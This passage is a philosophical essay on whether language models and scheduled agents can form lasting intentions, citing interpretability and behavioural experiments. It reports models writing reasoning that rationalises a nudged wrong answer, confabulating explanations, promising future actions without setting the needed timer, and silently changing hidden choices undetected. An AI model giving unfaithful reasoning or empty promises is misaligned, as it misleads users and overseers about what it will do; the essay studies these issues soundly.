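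The written decision may also be an inaccurate account of what happened. Maar and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often produced reasoning that justified it. In such cases the model already favoured the answer before it wrote the reasoning. A reader commenting on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's blog post about the rhyme study, compares this to planning a rhyme, because the model fixes on a number first and then finds steps that lead to it. If that is right, the model did settle on an answer in these cases, but it did so before writing the reasoning, and the reasoning played no part in settling it. Researchers can test this by changing the written decision and checking whether the answer changes too.

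### Keshet's argument that sampling is not choosing

Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, thinks that no evidence of this kind could be enough. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to attribute its actions to itself.
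3. This kind of agency is free will, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems, which include most large language models, lack intrinsic intentionality and can't attribute actions to themselves, so they lack free will in this sense.
5. Therefore they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

To support the link between responsibility and commitment, Keshet compares someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. People blame the deceiver because the deception expresses a course of action he has adopted as his own.

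Premise 2 depends on the technical term "intentionality", which means being about something and applies to beliefs and perceptions as much as to intentions. A thermometer that reads 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. When a person sees a dog in the yard, her thought about the dog has intrinsic intentionality because it means something to her whether or not anyone interprets it. Keshet applies the distinction to promises. Someone who intends to keep a promise understands the future action as something she is committed to, and can later recognize that she kept or broke the promise.

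Premise 3 gives an account of free will that does not depend on chance. Keshet holds that people act freely when they act for reasons and regard their actions as their own, and he accepts that they could do so in a fully deterministic world.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Keshet supports it with John Searle's claim that handling symbols by formal rules is not enough for understanding, and with Stevan Harnad's problem of how symbols can get their meaning if only other symbols define them. He adds that a model has no single point of view from which to endorse or disown what it produces. Sampling doesn't change this, he argues, because drawing a word at random makes the output less predictable without making anyone its author. He thinks the argument also applies to reasoning models, which may generate several solutions and keep the most common one but don't recognize any of them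 as better supported by reasons.

### Where Bratman's account differs

Bratman's theory of intention doesn't cover premise 1, which concerns blame and praise. A planner could have intentions without being responsible for anything, as a young child might. The theory doesn't need premise 3 either, since its account of what intentions do doesn't involve free will.

The disagreement is over premise 2. Keshet cites Bratman's essays in support, and Bratman's later work does discuss at length what it takes for an agent to govern her own life. But Bratman's basic account requires only that a state play the right part among an agent's other states, not that it also be meaningful *for* the agent. Keshet also uses "commitment" more broadly, to include owning an action and answering for it as well as being settled on it.

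Keshet replies to the functionalist that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. This answers someone who looks only at behaviour, but a functionalist of Bratman's kind also looks at how the internal states work together, which is what the experiments on "rabbit" examine. Keshet also says that internal organization isn't enough, but he then needs to explain what is missing and how anyone could tell whether a system has it. He allows that intrinsic intentionality may be physically realized, so he can't deny it to a model just because the model is a physical mechanism.

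Bratman's account also makes premise 4 a question that experiments can address. Keshet describes training as only predicting the next word of human text, which leaves out the later stages, in which models generate their own text. The claim that sampling is not choosing is correct but does little to support the premise. If a model chooses anything, it does so in the computation that sets the probabilities before the random draw, such as the one in which "repeat" or "switch" became dominant.

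Keshet's argument is stronger if he bases it on meaning. Bratman requires an agent's plans to be consistent with its beliefs, so a system whose states aren't about anything has no intentions on his account either. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions of the informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories of representation, the last of which explains what a state represents through its function. Williams is more cautious in a 2026 article listed on PhilPeople, calling it a live possibility that the structure of a model's internal states lets them represent the world beyond text, provided that researchers can rule out more modest explanations. Neither argument shows that anything has meaning for the model itself, which is what Keshet asks for.

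Keshet also observes that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. This observation is relevant on either view, and Keshet takes it as a sign that the model stands behind neither statement. For Bratman, the inconsistency matters only if the same agent made both statements, which depends on what carries over from one conversation to the next.

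## Whether an intention lasts from one turn to the next

The states found in the rhyming experiments last for a line of verse. But when an assistant says on Monday, "I'll send you the revised budget on Friday at nine," it expresses an intention only if what it settled on Monday can still affect what it does on Friday.

For plain chat, where the assistant has no tools and no memory beyond the session, there is a short argument that it can't:

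1. Nothing runs between turns.
2. On each turn, the model computes its reply afresh from its fixed weights and the text in the context.
3. So no state that the model forms on Monday can last until Friday.
4. To intend on Monday to act on Friday is to be in a state that can last until Friday and guide what one does then.
5. So the assistant can't have intended on Monday to send the budget on Friday.

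The first step is true, but it doesn't settle whether the intention lasts. On Monday night the accountant is asleep and isn't thinking about the budget, but she still intends to send it. If doctors cooled her body and stopped all activity in her brain for an hour, it would be odd to say that she woke up without any plans and had to make new ones. To keep her intention overnight, she needs a lasting trace of her decision that she can use in her thinking when she wakes. A language model's weights are the same on Tuesday as they were before the user mentioned the budget, so any such trace must be in the stored conversation.

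### An object that nobody has picked

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds used the game of twenty questions to test what a language model holds fixed during a conversation. One player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A model playing the first role will say it has thought of an object. But if the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. The researchers conclude that the model never commits to a single object and in effect keeps open every object that fits its answers so far.

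A person who had picked a violin would say "violin" no matter how many times we rewound the game. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the game into a classroom exercise, compares the model's version to one described by the physicist John Wheeler, in which there is no object at the start and the answers gradually create one.

Suppose an assistant writes on Monday, "I've decided what time on Friday to send the budget", and the user asks what time it chose. If the model is run several times from that point in the conversation and answers "nine" on one run and "noon" on another, the assistant hadn't decided on a time. Consistent answers, however, don't show that it had. A model that gives "nine" a probability of 0.99 will produce it on almost every run, even if it first worked out a time when the user asked.

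### Hidden numbers

Later experiments measured how often the supposed choice changes. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, gave a model ten numbers, told it to pick one secretly, and had a second model ask the questions. After every answer, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which number it had picked, so that this question didn't affect the main game.

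GPT-4o named a different number than it had the turn before in 43% of turns, and did so at least once in every game. The rate was 17% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6 and 100% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers had set the temperature to zero, so the changes came from the growing conversation, not from random sampling. When ten everyday things replaced the numbers, the rates were mostly lower (23% for GPT-4o, 12% for Claude), but every game with these two models still contained at least one change.

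Reasoning before answering didn't solve the problem. In the number game, it raised DeepSeek-v3.1's rate from 38% to 54% but lowered Claude's from 100% to 71%. Training helped more. When the researchers trained a small Qwen model to keep its probabilities close to those at the start of the game, its rate fell from 37% to 14%, but the model still switched at least once in 95% of games.

A judge model found no contradictions in GPT-4o's answers, so the other player would have had no reason to suspect that the number kept changing. An agent that replans every day can likewise appear to be keeping to one plan.

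### Hangman, with and without private notes

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, argue that a model with nothing but the visible conversation can't keep a secret choice at all. Write *H* for the conversation so far and *x* for the user's latest message. The reply *y* then comes from a probability distribution that depends on these two things alone:

*y* ~ π( · | *H*, *x*)

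Suppose a language model is hosting a game of hangman. The board shows "_ a _ e", which fits both "game" and "lane", and the user guesses M. The host must accept the guess if it had picked "game" and reject it if it had picked "lane". But the visible conversation is the same in both cases, so the model's probabilities of accepting or rejecting the guess are also the same, and they can't be right for both words.

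The proof assumes that the host could have picked either word. A model that always picked "jazz" after the same opening message could play a perfect game without storing anything, because it could work out "jazz" again on every turn. This is plausible, since *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that chat models have largely narrowed down the topic of their reply to an open-ended request before the first word, while models without the later stages of training have not. Still, a model that reliably arrives at the same choice hasn't necessarily made that choice in advance, just as a diner who would order the soup on any day of the week hasn't thereby decided on Monday to order it on Friday.

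In practice, models don't recover the same word. Baldelli and colleagues let each game run for four turns and then split it into several copies. They asked one copy to reveal its word and asked the others about five candidate words that all fitted the board. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. The table gives the percentage of 50 games that each model passed.

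| What the model could draw on | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The visible conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Its hidden reasoning from every turn | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Private notes, updated when it chose to | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 |
| Private notes, rewritten on every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

Four existing memory systems scored between 0% and 14%, because they save and retrieve what the two sides have said, and neither had said the word. In a second task, the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness. Notes rewritten on every turn raised GPT-OSS 120B's score from 26% to 96%, but raised the score of Qwen3 32B, which had a strong tendency to reveal the diagnosis, only from 12% to 18%.

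The researchers found the same failure in the commercial chat versions of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. More capable models have appeared since, but the main obstacle is the lack of a place to store a choice, rather than a lack of capability. A private note of under a hundred tokens is usually enough.

### A decision in writing

The model never states its choices in these games, but it does when it writes "I'll send you the revised budget on Friday at nine." If the user returns to the same conversation on Friday, the model's activations from Monday are gone, but the sentence they produced is still in the context, where every later token can depend on it. The third step of the argument overlooks this. Luo and colleagues found that models' targets drifted unless the chosen target appeared in the context.

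In plain chat, a written decision can serve as a modest kind of plan. Suppose the assistant writes, "Once you paste in the travel figures, I'll cut the totals by 5%." This plan needs no scheduler, because the message with the figures starts the model at the right moment, whereas a promise to act at nine on Friday has no such trigger. If the user first asks for help with an email and pastes the figures an hour later, and the assistant then makes the cut without reconsidering whether 5% is a good idea, the earlier sentence has done much of what an intention does.

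A written decision also preserves less than a person's decision does. The accountant knows on Monday that she'll probably ask the sales assistant for the figures and that Thursday has to stay free. A model may have represented similar things while writing its sentence, but in a later turn it can use only what it can recover from the text.

It also matters how the later turn uses the sentence. The model may treat nine o'clock as settled and work out what has to happen first. Or it may be continuing a document in which one speaker has mentioned nine o'clock, and repeat the time because consistent speakers are common in such documents. Either way, it would say "Yes, you'll have it at nine" on Wednesday. The replies should differ when the user makes a tempting request that would leave no time for the budget. If the sentence works as an intention, the model should point out the conflict unprompted.

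### What the cache holds

A language model predicts the next word using intermediate results that it computes from the conversation. As the model processes a token, each of its attention heads computes a "key" and a "value". The key works like an index entry for the kind of information available at that token, and the value holds the information. Software stores both in the KV cache. When the model reaches a later token, each head computes a "query", compares it with all its stored keys, and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best.

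In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) calculate how many stored values a token can draw on in Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model by today's standards. The model has 8 sets of keys and values in each of its 80 layers, so a token with a hundred tokens before it can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 stored values. Each value consists of 128 numbers, for a total of about 8.2 million. Claude's "rabbit" features reach the end of the line through such stored values.

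The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little for anyone to persist through the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the cache carries much richer information between steps, some of which resembles beliefs and intentions.

Their reply rebuts the claim that only words pass from one step to the next, but it doesn't show that the hidden choice in the guessing game lasts. When a conversation moves to another server, operators usually discard the cache and rebuild it by running the model over the transcript again. As Beckmann and Butlin explain, the same model and the same transcript produce almost exactly the same cache. The cache therefore can't preserve a choice that the transcript leaves open. If the assistant has written only "I've thought of a word", the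 rebuilt cache contains whatever the model computes from that sentence, and a word it never wrote down can be recovered only if the model would arrive at it again anyway.

Hidden reasoning matters here because it is text, even though the user doesn't see it, and the cache reflects it while it is in the context. According to Baldelli and colleagues, standard chat interfaces discard the reasoning between turns, so the cache for the next turn doesn't reflect it.

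In the budget example, the model may lose the reason behind its plan. Suppose its reasoning on Monday included "Nine, because the file lists the board meeting at ten." On Wednesday the user mentions that the board will now meet at eight. The accountant remembers why she picked nine, so she sees that she has to reconsider. A model that has kept "Friday at nine" without the reasoning must infer the connection again from the file, if the file is still in its context. Otherwise it may keep a pointless plan or reopen a sound one, because it can't tell which news affects the plan.

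### Did you mean to say that?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Jack Lindsey, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that tested whether a model uses its earlier internal states when it judges what it meant to say. Claude read a sentence and had to name the first word that came to mind. Lindsey replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked in the next turn whether Claude had meant to say that or it was an accident. Claude typically called it an accident.

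Lindsey then repeated the conversation, but added a representation of bread to Claude's internal state while it processed the original sentence. This made Claude more likely to accept "bread" as its own answer, and it made up an explanation of why the word had occurred to it. The text was the same both times, so Claude can't have been judging by the text alone.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* uses fifty random pairs of sentence and word to compare the effects of adding a representation of the matching word, adding one of an unrelated word, and adding none. Adding the matching word significantly reduced how often Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the inserted answer, but only when it was added in layers slightly past the middle of the model. Adding it after the inserted answer had no similar effect, which suggests that Claude checks the answer against its earlier state.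 The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, and many of the other Claude models showed a weaker effect.

This ability is unreliable. In a separate test, Lindsey told the models that he might inject a thought and asked whether they noticed one. Under the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials, and the standard models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Prompting can greatly increase how often a model reports an injected concept. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which reported them 0.3% of the time. After the model had read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported them 39.9% of the time, and false alarms increased by only 0.6%.

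Lindsey uses "intention" for a model's prediction of its own next word, and the cached state that Claude consults concerns what it was about to say a moment earlier. This is much less than having settled on an action for Friday. The experiment does show that a later turn can depend on how the model processed an earlier one, not only on the words in it. G. and Lindsey add that models seem to work out whether a reply was their own only when asked, immediately before answering. So they may not keep a standing record of what they meant.

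### Is a rebuilt intention the same intention?

If the assistant rebuilds its internal states on Friday from Monday's text, one could say either that it still has its intention or that it has formed a new one with the same content. Severe amnesia is a closer comparison than sleep, because a sleeping brain keeps its own trace of the plan. On Monday, a person with severe amnesia writes in her diary, "I'll send the client the budget on Friday at nine." By Tuesday she has forgotten it. On Friday morning she reads the entry, finishes the budget and sends it.

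Whether Monday's intention survived seems to depend on how she uses the diary. If she reads the entry as information about her past, weighs up whether sending the budget is a good idea, and decides to do it, she has made a new decision. If she instead opens the spreadsheet as soon as she has read the entry, like someone who has just remembered a plan, the diary is serving as her memory, and there is little reason to deny that she is carrying out Monday's intention.

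Her habits earlier in the week matter as well. On Wednesday, she might accept a colleague's invitation to an all-day workshop on Thursday because she hasn't looked at her diary. A person who checks her diary before agreeing to anything has a filter for conflicting options, which is half of what Bratman means by commitment. The assistant in plain chat is in some ways better off than she is, because the model processes the whole conversation again on every turn, as long as it fits in the context. But in a new session, it has no record of that conversation.

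Birch compares successive runs of a model to doctors in Britain, where patients used to see the same doctor every time and now see a different one with the same notes. He thinks it would be nonsense to claim that a full transcript made the next doctor the same person. A reply posted online, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, points out that two doctors differ in their brains and in everything else that has happened to them, whereas two runs of a model share their weights and their entire input. If the second doctor had the first one's brain and history of experience, it would no longer be obvious that the patient had a new doctor.

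Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether, when a cache is rebuilt, each server hosts a new individual that repeats its predecessor's history or a single individual persists and the software occasionally reconstructs its states. This question matters less for Bratman's theory than for survival. His theory requires Monday's decision to shape later thought and action without fresh deliberation, and a rebuilt state can meet that requirement.

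Forged entries are a harder problem. If someone else writes "I'll send the budget on Friday at nine" in the diary, the woman with amnesia will act on it as readily as on her own entries. She may well intend to send the budget when Friday comes, even though she didn't intend to on Monday. A researcher can change "nine" to "noon", for example, and see whether the plan changes. If it does, Friday's turn depends on Monday's sentence, but this doesn't show that anybody settled anything on Monday. Showing that requires evidence about how the sentence was produced, such as the evidence on planning within a single response.

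### Who would hold it?

An intention belongs to someone, and for a language model there are several candidates.

The model, meaning the weights and architecture, is the same on Monday and Friday. But Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people are not talking to abstract models. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he holds this partly because a model doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. Bratman's theory adds another reason, because it requires all of an agent's intentions to be consistent, and a single model serves many conversations at once. If the model held every plan made in them, it would intend to recommend a supplier in one conversation and to warn against the same supplier in another, with no way to notice the conflict.

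The hardware does not stay the same throughout a conversation either. One message may go to a server in New York and the next to one in Texas, and a single chip can process several conversations in parallel. Birch concludes that no single interlocutor is present throughout, and that users suffer from a "persisting interlocutor illusion". *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* answers with Chalmers's example of an online shopping cart, which also runs on many machines, yet is a real thing that keeps its contents while a customer browses.

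This suggests looking at the conversation. A *virtual instance* is a model running in one conversation, on whatever hardware. Chalmers prefers the *thread*, a series of such instances in which each takes over the conversation from the last, even if the company switches models midway. He thinks people talk to "quasi-agents", which have states that work in some ways like beliefs and desires, and that these quasi-agents are tied to threads. Beckmann and Butlin object that a new model can't use the old one's cache. If the switch came after "His hunger", the new model might well end the line with "habit" when the old one was going to end it with "rabbit".

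For Goldstein and Levinstein, the crucial question about a model's goals is whether its outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They think its behaviour in games suggests rich plans but doesn't settle the matter. They consider responding to the instability by counting each session as a separate agent. If a model recommends a supplier in one session and warns against it in the next, that is then no more inconsistent than two people disagreeing. But this doesn't help with the guessing game, where the object changes within a single session.

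The remaining candidate for the holder of an intention is the character the model portrays. Shanahan and his co-authors regard the model as a simulator that never commits to one character, just as it never commits to one object in a game of twenty questions. Beckmann and Butlin think this view gives too little weight to the assistant character, which developers train into the model and which recurs across conversations. Researchers have found directions in models' internal states that correspond to personality traits, and strengthening or weakening them changes behaviour in almost every context. So the holder might be the assistant character as a particular model plays it, within one conversation or across all of them. If a user persuades the model to play a villain on Wednesday, the character who spoke on Monday may no longer be there, even though the conversation continues.

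In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026), Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street also defend characters. They compare a chat to a game of Dungeons & Dragons, in which two players sustain their characters by modelling each other's minds. They rely on interpretationism, the view that something has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. By that standard, there is little reason to attribute the intention about Friday to the character in plain chat, because anyone who does will expect a budget at nine that never comes. There is more reason to attribute the plan to cut the totals once the user pastes the figures, because it predicts the character's behaviour better.

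The table shows whether each candidate would be the same on Friday as it was on Monday.

| Candidate | User returns to the conversation | User opens a new session | Company switches models, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware | Usually not | Usually not | Usually not |
| Virtual instance | Yes, if rebuilding preserves it | No | No |
| Thread | Yes | No | Yes |
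| Assistant character of one model, across conversations | Yes | Yes | No |

In the middle column, the two candidates that survive have no access to what happened on Monday. Lasting all week doesn't help a holder that has no access to the plan. The virtual instance and the thread fit Bratman's theory better because both follow the text that contains the plan.

Both also share a weakness of text, since people can copy and edit it. Suppose the user copies Monday's conversation just after the budget sentence and continues both versions, moving the delivery to noon in one and leaving it at nine in the other. The two copies now have incompatible plans, and each has an equal claim to continue the original. Neither has made a mistake, because neither has information about the other. A similar problem arises if the user regenerates Monday's reply until she gets a promise she likes, because the same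 model produced the rejected replies in the same situation, and one of them may have been a refusal.

Editing can change a plan without giving the assistant any reason to reconsider it. If a developer replaces "Friday" with "Thursday" in the stored reply, the assistant will work from Thursday in later turns. The inserted-word experiment gives only limited reason to think a model would notice. Claude disowned "bread" because the word didn't fit what it had been about to say, but the assistant could easily have written "Thursday at nine" itself.

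## Agents with stored plans, memory and schedulers

In plain chat, Monday's plan lasts only if the user returns to the same conversation. A scheduled agent can keep the plan in a file and start a new session by itself when the time comes. Suppose that the assistant tells the user "I'll send you the revised budget on Friday at nine", sets a timer, and saves this note before the session ends:

> Email the user the revised budget on Friday at 9:00, because the board meets at ten. Get the travel figures from the sales team by Wednesday evening. Revise the spreadsheet on Thursday.

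The table lists the steps of the plan over the week. For each step, it gives the part of Bratman's account that the step is meant to fulfill, the component that carries out the step, and what happens if that component fails.

| Step | Role in Bratman's account | Component | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes the note | Settling on an end and leaving details open | The model, if anything settles; the file keeps the result | Later sessions have no trace of the budget |
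| The agent schedules a task | Taking a necessary means in time | The model, by calling the scheduling tool | The plan exists, but nothing starts on Friday |
| The session ends | Lasting until Friday | The file store and the scheduler's list | A session may start on Friday with no plan to carry out |
| Other sessions run during the week | Working out means and filtering out conflicting options | The model, if the scaffold loads the note | Nobody asks for the figures, or the agent takes on work that conflicts with the budget |
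| Friday's session starts | Noticing that the time has come | The scheduler | The budget is ready but stays unsent |
| The model reads the note and acts or replans | Acting without reopening the question, unless there is cause | The model and the email tool | The agent decides afresh, or sends a budget that nobody wants any more |

An agent that sets only one timer on Monday, for Friday at nine, would start work on Friday with no travel figures and an unrevised spreadsheet. The accountant is awake on Wednesday and can think about the figures then, but the agent needs another timer to do so. If it also sets tasks for Wednesday and Thursday without the user asking, it has worked out some of the means to its end.

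The filter for conflicting options also works only if the session has loaded the plan. Suppose the user opens a new chat on Tuesday and asks the agent to lock the spreadsheet until Monday for an audit. The agent can point out the conflict if that session has loaded the note; otherwise it locks the file and Friday's run fails. Some products are built to avoid this. Anthropic explains that Claude checks its memory directory before it starts a task, if the developer has switched on the memory tool. LangChain's *MEMORY_SYSTEM_PROMPT* instructs agents that use such a tool to check their memory before doing anything else, and to assume that their context could disappear at any moment.

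A stored task can also fail because of how its scheduler works. OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* suggests running a task once in an ordinary chat and then telling ChatGPT when to run it again, which turns the request into a stored task. According to OpenAI, deleting the chat pauses the task. A user who deletes old chats on Wednesday would therefore suspend the budget plan without anyone reconsidering it. A task created inside a project also can't open that project's files, so Friday's run could start on time but without access to the spreadsheet.

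### What happens to the plan when the context fills up

A long task can produce more text than a model can process at once, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* warns that response quality falls as a conversation grows. Developers therefore shorten the context, which can affect a plan.

One method clears the results of old tool calls, such as the contents of a file the model opened. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, clearing starts by default once the context passes 100,000 tokens, and it keeps only the three most recent tool uses. If the travel figures came from an older call, the model can still see that it looked them up, but not what they were. With the memory tool switched on, Claude receives a warning as the context approaches the threshold, so it can save the figures to a file first.

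Another method, compaction, replaces older turns with a summary. In one of Anthropic's examples, it reduces a conversation of nearly 100,000 tokens to two or three thousand. The default instructions for the summary list much of what a planner would want to keep: the next steps, decisions and the reasons for them, and "Any promises made to the user". According to the instructions, the summary will let "you (or another instance of yourself)" resume the work, which leaves open who holds the plan.

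If the summary keeps the reason for choosing nine o'clock, the model in a later session can tell that it has to reconsider when the board moves its meeting to eight. But developers can have a cheaper model write the summary, and Anthropic says that the default summary may drop something a later turn needs. A summary can also keep the topic of a plan and lose the decision. A model that reads only "The user wants the budget on Friday" has to decide whether to send the budget, whereas "I have decided to send the budget on Friday" would show that this is already settled.

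OpenAI offers a form of compaction that carries earlier state and reasoning forward in an encrypted item. Users and researchers cannot read the item to check whether the agent's plan survived, so they have to infer it from what the agent does next.

### Promising without setting the timer

An agent can write "I'll send you the budget on Friday at nine" without scheduling anything. Tang and colleagues, whose tests of empty promises came up earlier, studied this by giving models different abilities. A set of basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator, lowered the small open models' failure rate from 45.9% to 32.8%. Adding a scheduler to the basic tools lowered it further to 14.8%. Adding a way to pass requests to human staff instead lowered it to 23.7%, and adding a memory that lasts across sessions lowered it to 28.8%.

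The researchers distinguish three ways in which a promise can be empty:

- In a *capability failure*, no tool can perform the action, as when an assistant without email says "I'll email you the summary".
- In a *temporal failure*, the action falls at a time when the agent won't be running, as when an assistant without a scheduler says "I'll remind you tomorrow".
- In an *agentive failure*, somebody else would have to act and the agent can't pass the job on, as when it says "A colleague will call you back".

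In plain chat, the budget promise is both a capability failure and a temporal one. None of the five setups had a tool for sending files, so the model could not have kept a promise to send the spreadsheet itself in any of them. Agentive failures were rare for a general assistant, at 1.3% of the promises it volunteered without tools. They rose to 27.3% when the model played a support agent for an energy company, a role in which it speaks for other people.

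Each ability mainly removed its own kind of failure. With a scheduler, which can start the agent at a set time but does not help it remember anything, temporal failures fell from 54.8% of volunteered promises to 0.2%, but almost a third of the promises still needed another ability the agent lacked. With memory, capability failures fell from 43.9% to 3.8%, but temporal failures still made up 59.5%, because memory alone does not start the agent at the promised time.

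Promises that the agent could have kept are better evidence about intention. With a scheduler available, the small models sometimes wrote "I'll remind you at 9 am" but never called the tool. They did this in 7.6% of the promises that needed a call, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for a missing detail. Means-end coherence requires that if someone intends to give a reminder and believes they can do so only by setting a timer now, they also intend to set the timer. So a model that promises a reminder without calling the tool either doesn't intend to give one, is incoherent, or wrongly believes that it will be running at 9 am anyway.

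In another test, the team told the models that they run only when the user writes or when a task they have scheduled comes due. If promises without a call had come mainly from a false belief about this, they should have become rarer. Instead, the rate rose to 14.0%, though the numbers are small enough that the rise could be chance. It seems more likely that in these cases the model produced what a helpful assistant would say, without any underlying state that prompted it to look for a way to keep the promise.

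The much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol left 1.2% of its promises without the necessary call. When it had a scheduler, it called an enabling tool in 34.8% of responses, and in most of another 36.5% it asked for details before acting. This is closer to how someone behaves who says "I'll do it" only after arranging to do it. (The test checks that a call exists but not what is in it, so a timer set for ten instead of nine would pass.)

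How often a model makes promises without tools does not reliably predict how it will use tools when it has them. Without tools, Llama 3.1 8B promised future action it could not carry out in 50.2% of its responses. With a scheduler, it backed 77.1% of its responses with a scheduler call, while each of the other small models did so less than half the time.

Tang and colleagues also compared three fixes. A developer can state the facts about the runtime, add rules that tell the model to call the right tool or admit that it can't help, or run an automatic check on each finished reply and have the model rewrite any that fail. The table shows the results for the small models.

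| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Refusals of requests it could have met, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | 7% |
| Facts about the runtime | 25.0% | 14.7% | 9% |
| Rules for using tools | 5.3% | 10.4% | 16% |
| Checking and rewriting | 3.4% | 2.3% | 8% |

Facts alone help only when the agent has no way to do what the user asks. Rules help more, but they also lead models to turn down reminders they could have set. Checking and rewriting has the lowest failure rate, but it changes only the reply. If the agent promised the budget for Friday without setting a timer, the rewritten reply tells the user that the budget won't arrive then, but it doesn't set the timer.

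### Checking a plan before acting on it

An agent that does set the timer may carry out a plan that no longer makes sense. *Proactive AI* (Yang, 2026) describes a user who has a job interview the next day. The assistant schedules the message "Good luck with your interview today!" for the morning. The user then says the interview is off, but the message still goes out.

Yang draws on Bratman and colleagues, and on Cohen and Levesque, for the idea that plans must persist but remain open to revision. Yang proposes keeping pending actions in a queue that the model can change whenever something happens. The queue holds two types of action. A *Send* action contains the text of a message that should stay relevant for a short while. A *Reconsider* action contains only a time at which the model will look at the situation and decide whether to write a message. Yang recommends Reconsider for follow-ups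 hours or days away, because their premises may change.

Neither type goes ahead merely because its time has come. Let *D* be the set of actions that are now due, *A* the set that the model approves, and *R* the set that it cancels, replaces or postpones. The controlling software accepts the model's decision only if:

- *A* ⊆ *D*, so the model approves only actions that are due;
- *A* ∩ *R* = ∅, so it doesn't both approve and change the same action;
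- *D* ⊆ *A* ∪ *R*, so it doesn't leave any due action undecided.

Suppose a message about the budget is scheduled for nine, and at 8:55 the user writes that the board meeting has been cancelled. The model receives both together and must approve or change the scheduled message. If it does neither, the software rejects the whole decision and schedules another attempt. If another message arrives while the model is working, the software discards the result and starts again with that message included.

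An action that isn't due yet stays in the queue unless the model changes it, which gives it modest stability. When it falls due, the model has to approve it again. The model may do so by default, checking only for news that undermines the plan, much as the accountant glances at her inbox before she sends the file. That is compatible with having settled the matter on Monday. But if the model considers from scratch whether sending the budget is a good idea, it is making a new decision, and Monday's plan has determined little more than when it makes that decision.

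The budget doesn't fit either type of action well. On Monday the model has no finished text to put in a Send action, and a Reconsider action would settle only that the model will think about the budget on Friday. Yang says explicitly that a Reconsider action is not a promise to send a message. Bratman's partial plans lie between the two types, because they fix the end and leave the content open.

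The framework's nearest equivalent to a commitment is a limit on silence, which the user can switch on. Once the deadline passes and contact is allowed, the model must write something and can decide only what. Because the user's setting imposes this requirement, the model has not committed itself. Yang has built a prototype but illustrates it with only one conversation, so it is unclear how consistently a model would keep to its queue in practice.

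### A notebook that works like memory

In a scheduled agent, a file holds the plan, a scheduler tracks the time, and a model does the reasoning. No single part does everything that the accountant's intention does for her, but one could argue that the intention belongs to the whole system.

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers make a similar argument about belief. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it, because the information guides both in the same way.

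They describe four features that make Otto's case convincing:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted it at some point in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

They are unsure whether a belief needs the last of these, since people may also pick up beliefs without being aware of it.

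A plan file can work much like Otto's notebook. The scaffold can load it into every session, and the model can treat the plan as settled instead of reconsidering it. The model also wrote the budget plan itself on Monday, although nobody knows whether anything conscious was involved. If Otto's notebook can hold some of his beliefs, we can't deny that the budget plan is part of an intention just because it is stored outside the model.

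If somebody takes Otto's notebook away, he still wants to see an exhibition and can decide to turn left at the corner, because the notebook extends a mind he already has. But without its files and timers, the agent is only a model in plain chat, where there is good evidence that it represents words ahead of time but much less evidence that it settles on anything. The argument from the notebook therefore supports the case for the agent only if the model can settle on something without those tools.

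### An institution that intends

In *Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022), Bratman argues that an organization can have intentions without having a mind like a person's. Brown (2025) explains in *Bratman on institutional agency* that an institution has rules of procedure that many of its members endorse, and it intends an action if those rules favour that action. Bratman imagines a company that intends to send medical supplies to a certain country. Some of its staff want to reduce suffering, others want to keep promises to donors, and others are thinking of the law. The company need not take a stand on which of these is its reason.

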